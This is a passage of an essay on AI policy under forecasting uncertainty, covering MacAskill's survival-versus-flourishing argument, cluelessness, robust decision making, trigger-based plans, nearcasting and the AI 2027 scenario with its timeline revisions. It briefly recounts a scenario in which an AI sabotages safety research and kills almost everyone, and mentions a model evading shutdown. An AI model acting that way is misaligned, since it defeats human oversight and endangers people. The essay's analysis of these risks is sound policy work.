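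### Surviving or flourishing

In Growiec and Prettner's model, any future with safe AI is one of abundance. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that humanity could survive and still miss most of what it might have achieved. To illustrate, he supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and that, if it does, its future will be only 10% as good as the best feasible one.

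| | Chance of survival | Value if humanity survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Survival made certain | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Surviving future made perfect | 80% | 100% | 80% |

Making survival certain would gain 2% of the best feasible value, while perfecting the future we get if we survive would gain 72%, or 36 times as much. Raising that future's value from 10% to 12.5% of the best feasible value would gain as much as eliminating the risk of catastrophe.

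The ratio changes quickly with the inputs. If S is the chance of survival and F is the value of the surviving future, the ratio equals S/(1 − S) × (1 − F)/F. With S at 95% and F at 5%, it is 361. With S at 80% and F at 60%, it is less than 3. People with different ethical views could put F at 5% or at 60%.

A more practical objection is that no amount of spending can guarantee a perfect future. With MacAskill's original numbers, one extra percentage point of F, the value of the future if we survive, is worth eight times as much as one extra point of S, the chance of survival. If a billion dollars could raise S by a full point but F by only a tenth of a point, spending it on survival would do slightly more good. MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his view is that people may not be able to improve F, and he claims only that the two kinds of work are of roughly similar priority.

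He also argues, in support of his view, that a world that only just avoids extinction is probably badly coordinated, so its future may be worse than average. If such worlds would reach only 5% of the best feasible value, saving all of them would gain 1%, not 2%. But he accepts that special obligations to people alive today generally favour preventing catastrophe. A future a tenth as good as the best one might still be wonderful for someone who is forty now, whereas extinction would kill them.

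### Effects that nobody can weigh

Both calculations assume that we can estimate how an action changes the distant future. The philosopher Hilary Greaves questioned this in *Cluelessness* (2016). Any small act, such as delaying a stranger by a minute, could change who is born centuries later. Greaves thinks we can ignore most such effects, because we have no more reason to expect good ones from acting than from not acting. The difficult cases are those where we have specific reasons to expect both large benefits and large harms, and no clear way to weigh these against each other.

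In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord suggests that export controls on advanced chips could help the United States keep its lead if transformative AI arrives soon. By 2035, however, they may have pushed China to build a better chip industry of its own. There are serious arguments on both sides about whether a longer American lead would make the world better in 2300.

Cluelessness is worse than ordinary uncertainty because it can leave expected value without a single answer. Suppose a law's effects over the next 20 years are worth +1, and its later effects could be worth anything from −10 to +10. Someone who weights all the later outcomes equally gets an expected total of +1 and supports the law. But equal weighting is a substantive assumption, and if another careful person can reasonably give more weight to the bad outcomes, they may get a negative total and oppose the law.

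People have to choose policies even when they can't predict the long-run outcome, so one sensible approach is to act on their best guess, although this doesn't make the guess reliable. Another is to rely more on effects that fade or that people can observe, and most laws' direct effects fade within decades. Near-term effects still give plenty of reasons to act on AI, since a disaster in 2040 would be terrible whatever it did to the year 2300. Long-run uncertainty most weakens the case for projects justified entirely by their effects in the distant future, such as writing rules today for the settlement of other stars. MacAskill notes that many people who work to prevent astronomical amounts of future suffering have concluded that they are "clueless" about how to do it.

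### When a higher estimate changes the choice

A simple decision shows how much a dramatic view of AI should matter. Consider a measure that would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by a twentieth. If the risk is 2%, the measure removes 0.1 percentage points, and if the risk is 10%, it removes 0.5. (These are the median LEAP expert's figures for 2100 under slow and rapid AI progress.) The measure is worth its cost if

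cost ÷ loss from a catastrophe < risk × 1/20.

The right-hand side is 0.001 at a 2% risk and 0.005 at a 10% risk. If a historical framing raises an official's estimate of the risk from 2% to 10%, it changes the choice only if the cost, as a share of the loss avoided, is between 0.001 and 0.005. The table uses an arbitrary round figure of $1,000 trillion for the loss from a catastrophe.

| Cost of the measure | Share of the loss | Choice at 2% risk | Choice at 10% risk |
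|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | 0.0005 | Adopt | Adopt |
| $3 trillion | 0.003 | Reject | Adopt |
| $10 trillion | 0.01 | Reject | Reject |

Most safety measures under discussion, such as testing models before release, would cost far less than $500 billion. An official who puts the risk at 2% and one who puts it at 10% should agree on those measures, as long as both believe they work. Framing the risk differently would also probably not raise an official's estimate fivefold. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, alarming headlines moved people's ratings by only 6% to 7% of the scale.

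Uncertainty about how well the measure works can easily matter more than uncertainty about the risk. If the measure might cut the risk by anywhere from a hundredth to a fifth, its benefit varies 20-fold, while the risk estimates of 2% and 10% differ only fivefold. The measure could also backfire, for example by moving development to a country with weaker rules. If it raised the risk by a twentieth, the expected harm would be five times as large at a 10% risk as at 2%. So the more dangerous an official believes AI is, the more important it is to find out which measures work.

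### Choosing without an agreed probability

Robust decision making is a method for people who can't agree on the probabilities of different futures. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set it out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts start with a proposed policy, use a computer to test it in thousands of possible futures, and look for the conditions in which it does badly. They then revise the policy and test it again. They wait until the end to ask how likely the bad conditions would have to be to justify a different choice. Water planners in the western United States have used the method to prepare for droughts that climate models can't predict precisely.

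This small example uses invented scores from 0 to 100 to measure how well things turn out.

| Policy | AI progress stalls | Rapid progress, AI easy to control | Rapid progress, AI hard to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do very little | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| Test models and prepare emergency plans | 48 | 95 | 50 |
| Halt development for decades | 40 | 50 | 60 |

A policy's regret in a given future is how far it falls short of the best policy for that future. The largest regret is 60 for doing very little, 50 for halting, and 10 for testing, so testing is the robust choice.

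Under the same scores, when progress is rapid, testing beats doing very little if the chance that AI is hard to control is above about 9%, and beats a halt if that chance is below about 82%. Two people who put the chance at 15% and 70% can therefore disagree widely about AI and still both support testing, but someone who puts it at 2% would do very little.

The method still depends on judgment. If testing scored only 5 when AI is hard to control, its largest regret would rise to 55 and the halt would become the robust choice. Analysts also have to decide which futures to include, and leaving one out amounts to giving it no weight.

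In their RAND review of AI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues recommend robust investments, meaning ones that would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through some unforeseen method. For governments, these include technical experts, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track trends, and forums for international coordination. Language models wrote most of the review's text, and the human researchers found misattributed quotations and nonexistent papers in the drafts. They say they checked every citation, but anyone who wants to rely on one of the review's factual claims should look up the original work. The policy recommendations depend less on individual factual claims.

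### Plans with triggers

A contingency plan sets out what a government will do if a particular event occurs, so officials don't have to agree beforehand on how likely the event is. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan this way. For AI, Sarma and colleagues suggest linking each kind of policy to a different kind of evidence.

| Policy | What should prompt it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security rules | A demonstration that AI has a dangerous ability | A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it |
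| Support for research, talent and computing | No trigger, as it should run continuously | Programmes take years to mature, and stopping and restarting them is costly |
| Help for displaced workers | Job losses, falling wages or sudden changes in productivity | Officials can measure these and adjust their response |

A government can wait for job losses before it pays out money to help workers, but it needs to prepare early because the insurance and retraining systems that would deliver the help take years to build.

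Sarma and colleagues give two examples of evidence that should make planners stop assuming transformative AI is far away: AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks without human help, and AI automating more than half of AI research. By late 2026, people could reasonably disagree about whether the first had already happened. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes AI doing enormous programming jobs, provided that the result is easy to check and the work needs few new ideas. Sarma and colleagues don't specify whether such jobs count.

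This kind of ambiguity is one reason Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires" that set off a policy automatically. They also point out that AI has passed professional examinations and outgrown tests that researchers designed to last for years, without any single milestone causing a dramatic change in policy. They prefer to use indicators to prompt a fresh assessment. But a government could keep reassessing and never act. As a compromise, it could name in advance the measure, the body that judges it, and a deadline for a public decision, while leaving the decision open. For instance, if an independent evaluator finds that a model can evade shutdown, ministers might have 30 days to restrict it or explain why they won't.

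### Forecasts of what a policy would change

Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to answer more conditional questions about policies. But as with the 2023 forecasts about an international pause, the difference between the forecasts with and without a policy may not be the effect of the policy itself.

More careful questions can reduce this problem. A forecaster could estimate the risk if a country's AI law passes by one vote and the risk if it fails by one vote, instead of just the risk if it passes. The two worlds should be almost identical before the vote, so any difference between the forecasts mostly reflects the forecaster's view of the law's effect. Nobody can score both forecasts, because only one of the worlds will exist. But forecasters could also predict nearer outcomes, such as how many companies test their models within two years, and build a record of how well they predict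 the effects of laws.

Karnofsky simplifies the problem in another way, which he calls "nearcasting." He asks what people should do if transformative AI arrives in a world otherwise much like today's, for example because companies build it soon with roughly their current methods. This lets people ask concrete questions about controlling AI, such as which existing company would run which safety tests, and what its managers would do if a model failed one while a competitor was three months behind.

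The assumption is more reasonable on some paths than on others. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* describes a path on which AI companies rapidly automate their own research while most of society barely changes. The key institutions would look much as they do now, and preparing to automate safety research would be especially valuable. On another path, AI transforms the economy first. AI is then a much bigger political issue by the time general AI arrives, and governments may be struggling to keep up with industry. A plan designed for today's ministries and companies might be useless there.

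The later transformative AI arrives, the worse nearcasting will do. Ord points out that by 2035 the United States would be in its third presidential term, counting the current one, and that different companies might lead the field. Nine years before he wrote, nobody had built a large language model. His median date for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range from three years to a century away. On those numbers, the scenario that nearcasting covers is less than 50% likely but still too likely to ignore.

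### Detailed scenarios and "AI 2027"

A scenario goes further than nearcasting by telling a complete story. The best-known example is Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025). In it, AI comes close to fully automating programming in early 2027, and China steals the leading American company's model. The AI then improves itself, and about a year after automating programming it is far better than the best humans at every mental task. Staff notice signs that it is sabotaging safety research, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending they carry on, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other they pause briefly, switch to a safer design and succeed.

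Writing out the details can expose gaps in an argument. Eli Lifland, one of the writers, says on the AI safety podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the team tried to write a happier ending in which controlling the AI took longer than a few months, but couldn't make the international politics seem realistic. This identifies the step they found hardest to believe, which another team could now try to work out, though it isn't evidence that such an ending is impossible. Details also help readers disagree precisely. For example, they can accept the theft of the model but reject the speed of the improvement that follows.

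The same details make the story very unlikely. Even if ten events each had an 80% chance given the ones before, all ten would happen only about 11% of the time. Some parts of "AI 2027" have less than an 80% chance. Lifland recalls giving perhaps 10% or 20% to the specific goals that the AI develops. Readers may not notice how unlikely the story is, because a vivid chain of events can seem more likely than its last event alone. In a 1982 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the United States would break off relations. Their estimates were higher than those of another group, who were asked about a break in relations for any reason.

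A story that picks the most likely event at every step can leave out events that will probably happen at some point. If a shocking event has a 3% chance each month, the story will never include one, even though there is a 67% chance of at least one over three years. Lifland uses the 3% example to explain why the team included some improbable events, and thinks they should probably have included more.

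The team also got useful feedback by making claims that people could check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that numerical measures of AI were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. Kokotajlo had also written a detailed scenario in 2021 that was largely accurate. Its errors included expecting American limits on chip exports in mid-2024, when they came in late 2022, according to his AI 2027 co-author Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. This record is impressive, but people noticed the 2021 scenario partly because it had succeeded, and one success can't show how often such scenarios come true.

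The team's dates have moved repeatedly. When they published the scenario, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for general AI, though their median dates were later. They then pushed their forecasts to later dates. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its programmers was late 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates and somewhat more confidence.

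The largest revision came on November 10, in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They all now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development substantially. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected such AI soonest, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

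Their main evidence was an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario on that measure. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of this happening by November had been less than 4%.

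Such a large surprise is a good reason to change your mind, and a team that revises its dates in public deserves some credit. But the estimate covers one company, and METR wouldn't have been surprised by an overall speedup of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. At the low end, AI would account for a speedup of only about 1.2 times. The revision also concerns when AI will arrive, while Lifland and colleagues call for an urgent pause or slowdown partly because they believe companies aren't on track to make such AI safe. The new evidence on speed does little to establish that.

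For planning, it matters more that the forecast has changed several times than which way it last moved. A ministry that built its strategy around the team's best single date would have had to rewrite it at least twice within a year. Ord recommends planning for a wide range of dates instead. He also warns that if a well-known year passes uneventfully, people may dismiss everyone who mentioned it, including those who gave it only as a possibility.

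### Waiting for better evidence

The case for waiting is that better information prevents expensive mistakes. Suppose the measure that cuts risk by a twentieth costs $2 trillion, and a catastrophe is again valued at $1,000 trillion. An official who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 2% or 10% can expect the measure to prevent $3 trillion in losses, so acting now gains $1 trillion. If she could wait and learn the true risk, she would adopt the measure only at 10%, when it would prevent $5 trillion in expected losses, a net gain of $3 trillion. She has a 50% chance of finding that the risk is 10%, so her expected gain from waiting would be $1.5 trillion.

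That result assumes the measure works just as well later. If the delay halves its effect, waiting gains only $250 billion, much less than acting now. In this example, waiting is better only if the measure keeps at least 80% of its effect. A law that companies could comply with in a few weeks might keep that much. Training hundreds of inspectors probably wouldn't, since AI could advance a long way before they were ready.

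Waiting also assumes that an answer will arrive in time. Ord thinks the uncertainty is unlikely to clear up until transformative AI is almost here, when only crude responses will be left. Disagreement among experts doesn't justify choosing the forecast one likes. Ord compares a minister who plans only for late dates to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

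Acting on a weak forecast also has downsides, and they are harder to see. For example, nobody can count the inventions that people never attempted. Sarma and colleagues note that badly designed rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, discourage developers from sharing their models openly, and block AI tools that would help with defence. If a small chance of an enormous disaster were enough to justify any precaution, it would also justify precautions that conflict with each other. In 1976, the United States vaccinated people against a swine flu pandemic that never came, and the vaccinations harmed some of them.

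Forecasts can also change what they predict. Gordon Moore's observation about the steady improvement of computer chips became a target that the industry planned around, and he later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". If a government announces that superhuman AI is two years away, the announcement may attract investment that makes the AI arrive sooner, or lead a rival government to start racing.

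Some policies do much more harm than others if the forecast behind them is wrong. Hiring people who can test AI systems is fairly cheap, and they would be useful even if AI progress stalled. Spending on society's general resilience, which Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan consider the most neglected defence, would also help against ordinary cyberattacks and epidemics. A government can justify both on quite weak forecasts. A ban lasting decades needs much better evidence, because it could deprive people of medicines and income and might be hard to lift. An intermediate option is a law that expires after three years unless the legislature renews it, which limits the damage from a mistaken forecast.

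Individuals and funders can divide their efforts in a similar way. Ord wants governments and universities to do more to prepare for early dates, when the world would be least ready, but suspects that AI safety specialists may already be concentrating on them too heavily. Writing a book takes about five years to have much effect, and he gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so the book would have about a four in five chance of coming out in time to matter. The same reasoning favours at least some slow projects, such as training students or founding a research field, even for people alarmed by the forecasts of November 2026. But anyone who fully accepts those forecasts should put much more effort into work that produces results within months.
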